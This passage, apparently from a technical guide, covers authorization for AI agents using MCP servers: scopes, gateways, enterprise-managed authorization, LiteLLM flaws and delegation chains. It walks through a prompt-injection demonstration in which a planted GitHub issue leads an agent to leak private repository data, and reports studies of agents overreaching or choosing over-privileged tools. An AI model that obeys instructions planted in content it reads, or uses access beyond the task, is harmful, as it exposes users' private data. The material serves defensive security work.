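A user who wants a summary of one document would then see a request for permission to delete files and manage accounts. Under the specification, this list is meant to contain only the scopes for basic functions, but a client can't tell whether the server's developer limited it that way.

Model Context Protocol justifies the fallback on the grounds that a general-purpose client knows little about each server and the user can decide on the consent page. But the same guidance warns that people abandon consent pages that list too many permissions. Others probably approve them without reading. The server's developer can fix the problem more easily by naming the scope in the refusal and keeping the list short.

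Well-designed scopes can still be too coarse for an agent. *Beyond OAuth* (2026) points out that a scope covers a kind of operation, whereas a task needs a particular operation on particular data. For example, if an agent needs to read one board presentation, a token with `files:read` also lets it read every other file the user can open.

Applications also often request more access than they use. *OAuthHub* (2026) examined 11 randomly selected applications. Slack's Google Drive add-on requested permission to see, edit, create and delete all of a user's files, although it only needed to create files or change how they were shared. Canvas, a learning platform, requested full access but only read files. The researchers couldn't see what closed-source applications did on their own servers, so some may use more of their access than the study found.

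### What ".All" grants in Microsoft's permissions

Many permissions in Microsoft Graph, the interface to Microsoft 365 data, end in `.All`, which Microsoft defines as covering every resource of a single type in an organization's directory. What an agent can access also depends on whether it acts for a user.

Microsoft gives the example of an application with the `Files.Read.All` permission. If the application acts for a user called Tom, it can read only the files that Tom can already open, but if it acts under its own identity, it can read every file in the organization. The second kind of permission is called an application permission, and an administrator has to approve it.

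The same scope therefore gives a much more powerful token when an administrator signs in than when Tom does. If a developer tests an agent with her administrator account and leaves the connection in place, the agent keeps her administrator access, regardless of the scope's name.

Microsoft's MCP servers for Microsoft 365 have permissions with similar names. In its Foundry documentation, Microsoft lists one for each server, including `McpServers.Mail.All`, `McpServers.Calendar.All` and `McpServers.M365Admin.All`. These permissions belong to an application called Agent 365 Tools, so the Graph definition of "All" doesn't necessarily apply.

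Microsoft's *Work IQ Mail reference (preview)* describes the mail server's ten tools. Three read, list or search messages, and the other seven create, update, send or delete them. The tools work on the signed-in user's mailbox, so when a user is signed in, `McpServers.Mail.All` doesn't give access to everyone's mail, and "All" seems to mean all the tools.

| Permission | Acting for | What the agent can do |
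|---|---|---|
| `Files.Read.All`, delegated | A user | Read the files that the user can open |
| `Files.Read.All`, application | Itself | Read every file in the organization |
| `McpServers.Mail.All` | A user | Read, send, change and delete the user's mail |

Graph permissions usually separate `Read` from `ReadWrite`, but the names of the MCP permissions don't make this distinction. An agent that only summarizes mail also gets permission to delete it. An administrator has to grant each permission before an agent can use the server, and can block a server for the whole organization, according to Microsoft's *Work IQ MCP overview (preview)*, but neither control separates reading a message from deleting one.

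Microsoft blocks certain high-risk Graph permissions for agent identities, and a registration that includes one fails with an error.

### When no permission is the smallest

The usual advice is to choose the smallest permission that works, but sometimes there isn't one. Xu (2026), in *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization*, analysed the tables in which Microsoft and Google list the permissions that each operation accepts. If `A(F)` is the set of operations that a grant `F` allows, then `F` is smaller than another grant `G` only when:

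`A(F) ⊂ A(G)`

Two grants can both be enough for a task while each allows something the other doesn't, so neither is smaller. This happened in about 30% of the Microsoft Graph tasks and 3.2% of the Google ones. Xu generated the tasks from the structure of the tables, so the percentages don't show how often a working agent encounters the problem.

Either `Directory.ReadWrite.All` or `DelegatedPermissionGrant.ReadWrite.All` is enough to list and create Graph records of the permissions that users have delegated to applications. The first reaches 355 endpoints and the second reaches 11. Microsoft's four-point privilege scale puts both at level 4, so an administrator who relies on the scale would see no difference between them.

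Most people would pick the permission with 11 endpoints, but the choice is harder in a Google example. An agent that needs to read the metadata of a project in BigQuery, Google's data warehouse, can have either a permission that covers 286 methods and includes writing or a read-only one that covers 565 methods across more services. The better choice depends on whether the owner is more worried about damage or disclosure.

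Xu also asked six frontier models to choose from lists of sufficient grants. In 99.0% of 1,708 decisions, they picked a grant with no smaller alternative. But in 22.1%, another option was at least as good on all four of Xu's risk measures, which counted operations, writes, services and administrative functions. Xu recommends showing the alternatives to the person who approves the grant. A model's choice is a reasonable starting point, but an administrator should check it.

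### Prompt injection with a valid credential

In May 2025, the security company Invariant Labs demonstrated what a manipulated agent can do with broad access. Invariant Labs' *GitHub MCP Exploited* (2025) describes a test in which Claude Desktop used GitHub's official MCP server. The test account had a public repository, where anyone could report a problem by opening an issue, and several private ones. The attack worked as follows:

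1. The attacker opens an issue in the public repository and includes instructions for an AI agent.
2. The user asks the agent to look at the repository's open issues.
3. The agent reads the planted issue and follows its instructions.
4. It reads the private repositories and puts what it finds into a pull request, a proposed change to the code, in the public repository.
5. The attacker reads the pull request, which is visible to everyone.

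The pull request revealed the names of private repositories, along with the test user's salary and plan to move to South America. The model was Claude 4 Opus, which was then very new. Invariant Labs built the accounts and repositories itself, so no real person lost data.

Authentication had nothing to detect here, because the token was genuine and the user was allowed to read the private repositories and open pull requests in the public one. Each tool call that reached the server had the right format. The server could not distinguish calls prompted by a stranger's issue from calls the user wanted, because the agent sends the same kind of request in both cases.

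A token limited to the public repository would have stopped the leak. A read-only token for every repository would have blocked the pull request, but an agent with another way to send data, such as email, could still have leaked the files. Signing in with OAuth instead of a personal access token wouldn't have helped, and neither would a shorter token lifetime, since the agent needed the token for only a few minutes.

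Invariant Labs recommends limiting the agent to one repository in each session. This would have stopped the demonstration at the first private repository, but it also prevents some ordinary work, such as copying a fix from one project to another. The company sells software that enforces such rules, but an owner can get much of the benefit from a token with narrower access.

### What GitHub has changed since the demonstration

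GitHub (2025) added secret scanning to its MCP server in August. The server checks tool calls involving public repositories for credentials, which blocks an injected instruction to publish an API key. It wouldn't have caught the leak in the demonstration, because salaries and travel plans aren't credentials.

In December, GitHub (2025) announced that the server now removes invisible characters and hidden formatting from issues and pull requests before the model reads them. This filters out instructions that a person couldn't see, but an attacker can still write instructions in visible text.

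The same release added lockdown mode, which hides from the agent any content in public repositories written by people who don't have permission to change the code. It would have kept the attacker's issue from reaching the agent in the demonstration. However, the owner has to turn it on, and an agent in lockdown mode can't help with bug reports from the public, which may be why the owner installed it. The mode has also had a flaw that, on servers shared over HTTP, made it check later users with the first user's credentials, according to GitLab's *Advisories for Golang/Github.com/Github/Github-Mcp-Server package*.

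In July 2026, Noma Security reported the same pattern in another GitHub product, Agentic Workflows, which runs AI agents inside GitHub. InfoQ's *Indirect Prompt Injection Exploits GitHub's AI Agent to Leak Private Repository Data* (2026) describes a workflow that read issues, replied with public comments and had read access to the organization's other repositories, including private ones. An issue in a public repository was enough to make the workflow post private data in a comment.

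The Next Web's *‘GitLost’* reports that Noma called the attack GitLost and said that GitHub couldn't fix it in code. The owner of such a workflow can still remove the access to private repositories that the attack depends on, since a workflow that answers public issues rarely needs it.

### Step-up authorization

In step-up authorization, an agent starts with few scopes and asks for more when a tool needs them. If a user asks an assistant with read access to correct a slide, the server refuses and names the missing scope, as in this shortened reply:

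```http
HTTP/1.1 403 Forbidden
WWW-Authenticate: Bearer scope="files:write",
  error="insufficient_scope",
  error_description="Editing this file needs write access"
```

The client then requests its old scopes together with the new one, and repeats the call once the user approves. If the server keeps refusing, the client should give up after a few attempts. A program that runs with no user present can't ask for approval, so it may have to stop at the first refusal.

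According to GitHub (2026), its remote MCP server uses these on-demand requests for OAuth tokens. For one older type of personal access token, the server instead hides the tools that the token's scopes don't cover.

If the server's developer asks only for the scope that the current call needs, access stays narrow but the user may be interrupted often. The Model Context Protocol guidance recommends adding related scopes that people commonly use together, which reduces interruptions but broadens access somewhat. If one call needs several scopes, the server should name them all at once so that the user doesn't have to approve them one after another. It should also log each increase so that an investigator can see when the agent gained a permission.

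Because each new request includes the old scopes, an agent's access tends to grow. If a user asks the agent to delete one file in March, it may still have permission to delete files in June. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) proposes that agents should consider the downside of holding unused permissions when they plan, and should be able to release them. The step-up procedure has no way to release permissions, so an operator who wants to reduce access has to end the grant and make the user start over.

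Step-up authorization helps against prompt injection when the attack needs a scope that the agent doesn't have. If a user asks for a summary and then sees a request for permission to delete files, that strongly suggests something is wrong. In the GitHub demonstration, the token already allowed everything the attacker wanted, so the user would not have seen such a request.

### Checks on tools and arguments

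Before running a tool, the server has to check both the token's scopes and the user's own access to the record. A simplified version of the two checks might look like this:

```python
REQUIRED_SCOPE = {
    "read_record": "records:read",
    "delete_record": "records:delete",
}

def authorize(token, tool, record):
    needed = REQUIRED_SCOPE[tool]
    if needed not in token.scopes:
        raise InsufficientScope(needed)
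    if token.user_id not in record.allowed_users:
        raise Forbidden()
```

As with state handles, the user ID must come from the verified token. If the login service has broad scopes that include narrower ones, such as an `admin` scope that includes reading, the code must accept the broad scope where it requires a narrower one. Otherwise, it will turn away administrators.

Even these checks leave much of an agent's behaviour uncontrolled. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) distinguishes five levels at which a system can limit access. The examples below apply them to an invented mail assistant:

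| Level | Example |
|---|---|
| Tools available | The assistant has no tool for deleting mail |
| Each call | It can't send mail while it is summarizing |
| Arguments | It can write only to addresses inside the company |
| Data returned | The server removes account numbers before the model sees a message |
| Delegation | A second agent that helps it can read only one folder |

The easiest level to control is usually the list of tools. Since December 2025, a user of GitHub's MCP server has been able to enable individual tools with a header:

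```http
X-MCP-Tools: get_file_contents,issue_read
```

An agent connected this way has no tool for opening a pull request. GitHub presents the setting mainly as a way to save space in the model's context. The setting doesn't limit the token's permissions, so a thief could use the same token with every tool enabled.

Most hosts ask for permission for each tool without considering the arguments passed to it. *Options, Not Clicks* (Li, Khabra and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that searches a sales folder for prices. The user gets tired of the prompts and chooses "Always Allow" for the search tool. Later, the agent uses the tool to search the user's entire home directory, and the host doesn't ask again.

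The program ConLeash runs between the host and the MCP server. For each call, it records where the data comes from, where it goes, how sensitive it is and what the call changes. If an earlier approval covers all four, the call proceeds. Otherwise, the user chooses between narrower and broader permissions, such as for this file or this folder. Users can also set rules that no later approval overrides, such as never sending files from outside the project to an external address.

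In tests on 984 recorded tasks from 13 MCP servers, ConLeash allowed 98.3% of harmless calls without prompting the user and caught 99.4% of calls that exceeded the user's permission. It added 8.2 milliseconds to each step, too little for a user to notice. On 50 real agent sessions, it missed 13 of the 291 calls that crossed a boundary (about 4.5%). Li and colleagues built the main test set themselves and excluded malicious MCP servers, so the real-session result is probably the better guide to ordinary use.

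Another approach is to make agents less likely to choose tools with more privilege than they need. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* cites a test of 11 agents in 544 scenarios, in which six agents chose an over-privileged tool in over 30% of cases. *When Lower Privileges Suffice* (2026) describes two remedies. One is an instruction to prefer low-privilege tools and retry them before moving to a stronger one. The other is additional training with the same aim. Both may reduce mistakes, but an agent that follows an injected instruction can still use everything its credential allows.

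### How well people judge approval requests

A person who approves each tool call could in principle catch what the other controls miss. Foundry requires approval for every call by default, and a developer can exempt particular tools. For the mail server, the setting might be:

```json
"require_approval": {
  "never": [
    "mcp_MailTools_graph_mail_getMessage",
    "mcp_MailTools_graph_mail_searchMessages"
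  ]
}
```

The agent can then read and search mail without approval, but still needs approval to send or delete it. Foundry also accepts a list of tools that require approval, but a list of exemptions is safer here because Microsoft warns that it may rename these preview tools. A renamed tool that no longer matches the exemption list will need approval again, whereas it might run without approval if Foundry used the other list.

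How much protection this gives depends on what people approve. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, tested 113 people without a software background. Each supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, 7 of which went beyond what the user had asked for. One group approved every action, another had a model review the actions, and a third set rules in advance for spending, sending, deleting and reading private information.

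Standing rules blocked the smallest share of overreaching actions. People in that group set 140 rules, four each, so there were 35 people and 245 chances for the agent to overreach. The agent carried out 148 of those actions, or 60%. Yan reports that requiring people to approve every action blocked 20.1 percentage points more, which implies that about 40% still went ahead. When a model reviewed the actions instead, about 46% went ahead.

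The rules failed mostly because people put off the decisions. They could choose "allow", "ask" or "never", and they chose "ask" for 114 of the 140. Of the 148 actions, 133 went ahead because the user approved them when asked. The rules reduced the average number of prompts from 18.0 to 10.9, but they didn't reliably save time once Yan included the time spent setting them up.

The agent in the study overreached without an attacker. An attacker would try to make such requests look routine, so people might approve even more of them. But people may be more careful with their real mail and money than in a simulation.

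Approval pages also make the decision needlessly hard. In *Model Context Protocol Threat Modeling and Analyzing Vulnerabilities to Prompt Injection*, Huang, Huang and colleagues (2026) found that the clients Claude Desktop and Cline showed all of a call's parameters but made users scroll sideways to read long ones. An attacker could put stolen data in the part that was off screen.

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files. Problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases, the user had set the agent to run without asking, often to avoid hundreds of prompts in a session. In 31, the prompt contained too little information. For example, a request to run `python3 setup.py` looks harmless, but the script can contain anything.

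Human approval works best for a small number of actions with obvious consequences, such as sending a message outside the company or deleting a record. Scopes and argument checks can restrict other actions without interrupting anyone. The drawbacks of these controls are hard to compare because researchers don't yet agree on what to measure. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* suggests measuring wrongly refused calls, the burden on users and added delay, as well as the attacks prevented.

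### An invented example in record-hours

A simple calculation shows how scope and lifetime combine. In this invented example, an MCP server holds 50,000 customer records. It has 200 users, and each may see 250 records that no other user can see. The exposure from one stolen credential is:

`record-hours = records within reach × hours the credential stays valid`

| Stolen credential | Records | Hours | Record-hours |
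|---|---|---|---|
| Shared key, valid for a year | 50,000 | 8,760 | 438,000,000 |
| Managed-identity token, valid for an hour | 50,000 | 1 | 50,000 |
| User's access token, valid for an hour | 250 | 1 | 250 |

Replacing the key with a managed identity divides the exposure by 8,760, entirely because the token expires sooner. Using each person's own token divides it by another 200, because a thief can reach fewer records. This second reduction applies only if the backend or the MCP server applies the user's permissions. If the server reads every record for anyone who signs in, a user's token creates the same exposure as the managed identity's.

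Anyone who finds an open server's address can access all 50,000 records without stealing a credential. If the server stays online for a year, the exposure is 438,000,000 record-hours, the same as for the shared key.

A refresh token can undo much of the advantage of a user's token. If a thief takes one that works for 90 days, the exposure rises from 250 record-hours to 540,000:

`250 records × 90 days × 24 hours = 540,000`

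Storing many users' tokens in one place can remove the benefit of limiting each token to one user's records. An attacker who copies the whole store can reach all 50,000 records (200 sets of 250). If the stored access tokens last an hour, the exposure is the same as from losing the managed identity's token. With 90-day refresh tokens, the exposure is 108,000,000 record-hours, about a quarter of the figure for the shared key.

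Record-hours can also mislead. The single refresh token scores more than ten times as high as the managed-identity token, but losing the managed-identity token is probably worse. A thief may need only a few minutes to copy 50,000 records, so the remaining hours add little. Lifetime matters more when the thief finds the credential late, in an old log or backup, or when new records keep arriving.

A manipulated agent doesn't fit the formula well either, because nobody steals its credential. The agent can reach 250 records if it acts for one user and 50,000 if it uses the managed identity. A short token lifetime offers little protection, because Foundry or the client gets a new token whenever the agent needs one.

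The calculation weights all records equally and leaves out writing and deletion, although a credential that can delete 250 records may do more harm than one that can read 50,000 public ones. It also leaves out how likely a theft is and how soon the owner would notice. A shared key exposes 1,200,000 record-hours instead of 438,000,000 if the owner revokes it after a day, but the owner first has to find out that someone else is using it.

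## Gateways and company-managed authorization

A company with 20 agents and 30 MCP servers could have 600 connections, each with its own credential and permissions. An MCP gateway is a program that sits between them. Every agent connects to the gateway, and the gateway connects to every server, so the company has only 50 connections.

### Why companies use a gateway

Administrators often don't know which MCP servers employees have connected to their agents. The Agentic AI Foundation says a company needs to control which users can reach which servers, which clients or agents can start a connection, and which outside applications are approved. A gateway lets administrators keep the server inventory, access rules and logs in one place.

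A gateway also lets a company take backend keys off employees' laptops. The keys stay on the gateway, and each laptop needs only a credential for the gateway, preferably a short-lived token. A malicious package on the laptop can still steal that token, but the thief can use it only for tools that the employee is allowed to call, and an administrator can block the token at the gateway.

LiteLLM is a widely used open-source gateway that gives developers a single interface to many companies' language models. Companies use it to manage API keys and costs centrally, according to Help Net Security's *LiteLLM vulnerability under active attack, CISA warns (CVE-2026-42271)*. It can also connect agents to MCP servers.

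These benefits depend on agents using the gateway. If an MCP server also accepts direct connections, an employee with an old key can bypass the gateway's rules and logs. The company therefore has to revoke the old keys and make each server accept requests only from the gateway. A gateway on the company's network also can't inspect messages to local servers that use stdio.

### A request through a gateway

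Suppose a salesperson asks an assistant for a customer's latest invoice, and the company keeps invoices behind an MCP server. A request through the gateway could work as follows:

1. The client sends a `tools/call` request for `read_invoice` to the gateway, with the salesperson's access token. The token's audience is the gateway.
2. The gateway verifies the token and reads the salesperson's identity from it.
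3. It checks whether the company's rules allow this person and this agent to use the tool, and logs the decision.
4. It removes the salesperson's token and attaches a credential for the invoice server.
5. The invoice server checks that credential, then reads the invoice from the database with a credential of its own.
6. The result returns through the gateway, which can remove sensitive fields before the model sees them.

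The gateway splits the first hop in two, and the credential it attaches in step 4 determines whether the salesperson's identity gets any further:

| Credential the gateway sends | Whom the invoice server can identify |
|---|---|
| A shared key or the gateway's managed identity | Only the gateway |
| A shared key, with the salesperson's name in a header | The salesperson, if only the gateway can send that header |
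| A token issued for the salesperson and the invoice server | The salesperson |

The gateway can't simply forward the salesperson's original token, because MCP forbids token passthrough.

With a shared key, only the gateway's rules stop the salesperson from reading other teams' invoices. A mistake in those rules exposes every invoice the key can reach. Unless the gateway passes on the salesperson's name, only the gateway's log will contain it.

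The third method is the safest, because the invoice server can apply the salesperson's permissions. The Agentic AI Foundation describes a gateway that works this way, exchanging the user's identity token for one the server accepts. The salesperson's identity may still not reach the database if the invoice server connects to it with its own managed identity.

### How Enterprise-Managed Authorization works

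To exchange tokens like this, the MCP server has to trust the company's identity provider, the service employees use to sign in to work applications. On 18 June 2026, the MCP project announced a stable extension for this in Model Context Protocol's *Enterprise-Managed Authorization* (2026). The extension works with or without a gateway.

According to the announcement, when companies rely on ordinary user consent, new employees have to connect every server themselves, security teams can't enforce a consistent policy, and employees can connect a personal account to a work tool by mistake.

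The extension moves the decision to the identity provider, which issues a signed statement called an Identity Assertion JWT Authorization Grant (ID-JAG). Parecki, McGuinness and Campbell (2026), in *Identity Assertion JWT Authorization Grant*, define its format and the sequence for using it. If an employee's assistant needs to read from an outside company's file store, the sequence is:

1. The employee signs in to the assistant through the identity provider, and the assistant receives an ID token, which is proof of that sign-in.
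2. The assistant sends the ID token to the identity provider and asks for an assertion for the file store.
3. The identity provider checks the company's policy, such as the employee's role and groups. It can refuse, or grant fewer scopes than the assistant requested.
4. The assistant sends the assertion to the file store's authorization server, which returns an access token.
5. The assistant calls the file store's MCP server with that access token.

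The request in step 2 might look like this, without the part that authenticates the assistant itself:

```http
POST /token HTTP/1.1
Host: login.company.example
Content-Type: application/x-www-form-urlencoded

audience=https://auth.files.example
&grant_type=urn:ietf:params:oauth:grant-type:token-exchange
&resource=https://mcp.files.example/mcp
&requested_token_type=urn:ietf:params:oauth:token-type:id-jag
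&subject_token=ID_TOKEN
&subject_token_type=urn:ietf:params:oauth:token-type:id_token
&scope=files:read
```

The assertion contains these fields, followed by the identity provider's signature:

```json
{
  "jti": "a71c5e90",
  "iss": "https://login.company.example",
  "sub": "employee-417",
  "aud": "https://auth.files.example",
  "client_id": "https://assistant.example/client.json",
  "resource": "https://mcp.files.example/mcp",
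  "scope": "files:read",
  "iat": 1781000000,
  "exp": 1781000300
}
```

The assertion's audience is the file store's authorization server, not its MCP server, so the assertion can't replace an access token. The authorization server must check that it is the named audience and that the client presenting the assertion is the one in `client_id`. Another application that steals the assertion would therefore need the assistant's credentials to use it.

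The file store's authorization server can still reject the assertion or narrow the scopes under its own rules, and it issues the access token itself.

### The consent that users no longer give

An administrator has approved the assistant's access to the file store, reviewed the scopes and chosen which account to connect for everyone in the employee's group. The employee no longer makes these decisions and never sees the file store's consent page.

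This should protect employees from some of the attacks on consent pages. The file store's authorization server doesn't send a code through the browser, so an attacker has no redirect address to change. But if the file store keeps its ordinary sign-in page for other customers, attackers can still target that page.

The drawback is that an assistant may have access to more servers than its user needs. An employee who only asks about meetings could have an assistant that can read the file store and the issue tracker as well as the calendar, and a prompt injection in a calendar invitation could exploit its access to all three. Administrators can limit this by enabling servers for particular groups instead of the whole company. The host can still ask the employee to approve individual tool calls, since the extension replaces only the consent page.

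### What the extension doesn't cover

Both the client and the server's authorization server must already use the company's identity provider for sign-in. Large business applications often do, but a small public MCP server may not. Parecki and colleagues also recommend the method only for clients that can keep a credential secret, so most desktop programs should use the ordinary sign-in unless a service run by their developer handles the exchange.

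The extension's documentation, Model Context Protocol's *Enterprise-Managed Authorization*, says that revoking an employee's access at the identity provider works "immediately across all MCP clients." This is true for new assertions, but, as with ordinary OAuth, an access token that the file store has already issued may keep working until it expires. In the sample messages from Parecki and colleagues, the assertion lasts five minutes and the access token lasts 24 hours. A company that needs to remove people quickly should ask how long each server's tokens last.

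Individual tool calls also don't pass through the identity provider. Its log shows that the employee's assistant got access to the file store at 9 a.m., but not that it deleted a folder at 10. A gateway can record or block the deletion, so a company may want both a gateway and an identity provider.

### Adoption by December 2026

Okta was the first identity provider to support the extension. Anthropic added it to Claude, Claude Code and Cowork, and Microsoft added a preview of it to the code editor Visual Studio Code. In June, the Model Context Protocol project listed seven companies whose servers supported it: Asana, Atlassian, Canva, Figma, Granola, Linear and Supabase. WorkOS, which sells login software, later reported that Datadog, Notion and Slack had added support and that Exa, Miro and Zoom would follow.

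Some of the listed support is incomplete. Atlassian, for example, describes its version as a private beta. Few identity providers were available at launch, although the Agentic AI Foundation has since described a setup with Keycloak, an open-source alternative to Okta. The OpenID Foundation (2026) included the extension in an event where companies tested whether their products worked together. These announcements are about products, so they don't show how many companies have turned the extension on.

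The extension is stable, but the assertion format it relies on was still an Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) draft in May 2026. Developers may have to update their software if the format changes.

Anthropic's *Enterprise Managed Auth* adds an option in which Claude, rather than the customer's identity provider, issues the assertion. This could help companies whose identity provider doesn't support the format yet. But a server that accepts these assertions relies on Anthropic to identify the employee correctly, so its owner should decide separately whether to trust each issuer.

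### The LiteLLM authentication flaw

Moving credentials from laptops to a gateway makes the gateway a more valuable target. Microsoft (2026) warns that gateways and similar systems concentrate credentials, data access and the ability to run programs. Its investigators had recently seen attackers target a LiteLLM gateway and two other kinds of AI system.

LiteLLM's MCP endpoint had a flaw, CVE-2026-59822, that let callers in without a valid key. The security company Corgea traces it to the `Authorization` header, which could contain either a LiteLLM key or an OAuth token. According to OSV's *CVE-2026-59822* (2026), LiteLLM could treat an invalid key as an OAuth token and continue with an empty user record instead of rejecting the request.

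The empty record carried no restrictions. Wiz's *Inside 90 days of attacks on AI infrastructure* reports that any made-up token therefore gave full access to the gateway's MCP tools. The flaw didn't give attackers administrator rights over LiteLLM, but they wouldn't have needed those rights to read customers' records through a customer-database tool.

Expert Insights' *LiteLLM Security Gaps Open Paths to Cloud Compromise* dates the patch to April 2026 and the first exploitation to 7 July. Wiz saw the attacks on honeypots. On 2 September, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) added the flaw to its catalogue of vulnerabilities that attackers are known to use, citing "evidence of active exploitation" in an alert that Viry.cz's *CVE-2026-59822* reproduces. Neither Wiz's observations nor the alert shows how many companies lost data. Anyone running LiteLLM needs version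 1.84.0 or later.

How much an attacker could do depended partly on the credentials that the gateway sent to MCP servers. A shared key would have worked for anonymous callers, who would have had access just as they would on an open server. A gateway that exchanged each user's own token would have had no valid token to exchange for an anonymous caller.

### Default keys and other LiteLLM problems

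In February 2026, Wiz scanned 3,074 LiteLLM gateways that anyone could reach from the internet and found that 294 (9.6%) accepted the default master key, `sk-1234`. Of those, 191 required no authentication, so they would have accepted any key. The other 103 apparently did check keys, but their owners had never changed the default.

LiteLLM's default master key is a separate problem from CVE-2026-59822, and installing the patch doesn't fix it. It is potentially worse, because anyone who has the master key has administrator access. According to Expert Insights, Wiz found that LiteLLM still used the default key in two common types of installation. An owner should replace it with a long random key before connecting the gateway to anything.

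LiteLLM had several other serious problems in 2026:

- Two malicious releases, 1.82.7 and 1.82.8, sent cloud credentials and other keys to attackers, according to Wiz's *Three’s a Crowd*.
- A flaw in the code that checked API keys let attackers read the gateway's database and possibly change it. Paganini (2026), in *U.S. CISA adds a flaw in BerriAI LiteLLM*, reports that attackers exploited it within days of its disclosure.
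- CVE-2026-42271 let attackers run commands on the gateway. CISA confirmed in June that they were using it.
- Obsidian Security's *Breaking LiteLLM* describes a series of flaws through which an ordinary user could become an administrator and run code on the gateway.

According to Obsidian, such a takeover would give an attacker the master key, the database password, the key for every configured model provider, and credentials for MCP servers. LiteLLM encrypts the keys in its database, but the decryption key is on the same machine. Wiz also saw attackers search the memory of a running gateway for its master key, so moving secrets out of files doesn't fully protect them.

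eSecurity Planet's *Wiz Finds Active LiteLLM and MCP Attacks Targeting AI Infrastructure* advises companies whose gateway has been broken into to review every credential, MCP connection and service it could reach. That is a large job if the gateway has 30 servers behind it, whereas a break-in on one employee's laptop might expose only a few keys.

A company can reduce this risk by keeping the gateway off the public internet and running a separate one for its most sensitive servers. For a small team with three or four servers, a gateway may create more risk than it removes. A large company probably has more to gain, because without a gateway it has to find and replace keys on thousands of laptops. But it has to protect the gateway as carefully as its login system.

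Enterprise-Managed Authorization concentrates risk in the identity provider instead. An attacker who took control of the provider could issue assertions for any employee to every server that trusts it. Companies already accept much of this risk when they use single sign-on, since the same attacker could sign in to those applications as any employee.

### Telling the agent apart from its user

The salesperson's access token doesn't necessarily show whether they clicked a button or an agent acted for them. The assertion's `client_id` identifies the application, but one application may run many agents. Microsoft's agent identities distinguish agents within its own platform, but other companies' servers need a common format to tell them apart.

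OAuth's token exchange standard already has a field for this, called `act`. Suppose an employee asks a scheduling agent to arrange a trip, and that agent passes the booking to a travel agent, which is also software. The token for the booking server could record all three:

```json
{
  "sub": "employee-417",
  "aud": "https://mcp.travel.example",
  "scope": "trips:book",
  "act": {
    "sub": "travel-agent",
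    "act": {
      "sub": "scheduling-agent"
    }
  }
}
```

The outer `act` field names the agent making the request, and the inner one names the agent that delegated the job to it. The booking server could use this record to accept bookings from the travel agent and refuse them from an agent that only answers questions. An investigator could also see which agent made a booking the employee didn't want.

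Enterprise-Managed Authorization doesn't yet provide this record reliably. Parecki and colleagues allow an `act` field in the assertion, but leave future specifications to define how an identity provider should verify the agent. They warn that without that verification, a client could combine a real employee's token with an unrelated agent's and make that agent appear to have more authority than it has.

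### Proposals for delegation chains

Several IETF drafts from 2026 try to fill these gaps. *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation* (McGuinness, 2026) proposes a common way to name agents in assertions and access tokens, so that the booking server still receives the agent's name after one is exchanged for the other. In a separate post, McGuinness points out that the `sub` field is ambiguous today because it may refer to a user, an ordinary program or an AI agent.

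The token above names the agents but doesn't record what each one was allowed to do. If the scheduling agent sets a $500 limit, the booking server can't learn of it from the token. IETF's *Delegation Chain for OAuth 2.0* (2026) identifies this problem and a second one, which is that the authorization server writes the chain without cryptographic confirmation from the agent that delegated the task.

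A full chain can also reveal too much. The booking company might learn which other agents its customer uses, and in what order. *Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026) defines six versions of the chain, some of which disclose only part of it. Partial disclosure protects privacy but gives the server less information for its decision.

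Sweeney (2026) argues in *Credential Delegation for AI Agents* that OAuth has no suitable identity for short-lived agents because clients have to register in advance. This overstates the problem for MCP, where clients can use client ID metadata documents instead of registering. But a thousand agents running inside one application would all share the same document, so the server still couldn't tell them apart.

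None of these drafts is a standard, and a company can't assume that its servers will understand them:

| Mechanism | What it can record | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's agent identities | The agent, and the user if they sign in | Deployed on Microsoft's platform |
| Enterprise-Managed Authorization | The user and the client application | Deployed, with a draft assertion format |
| The `act` field in token exchange | The user and each agent | Published standard, but optional |
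| McGuinness's actor profile | The user and agent, in the same form across token types | Draft, April 2026 |
| OAuth delegation chain | Limits set at each step, with the agent's confirmation | Draft, June 2026 |
| Verifiable actor chains | All or part of the chain | Draft, June 2026 |

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is at an earlier stage. In February, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and Artificial Intelligence Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) proposed a project to demonstrate how companies could apply existing identity standards to agents. The paper received more than 600 formal responses, according to *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026). NIST has published a summary of them and is still collecting comments.

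In a post based on those responses, NIST argues that many security problems with agents are ones identity systems have had for decades, and that developers should start with existing standards. Companies can do some of this now by giving each agent its own client ID or managed identity and having the gateway log that identity next to the user's name. Even a perfect log wouldn't show whether the user or a planted instruction prompted an action.
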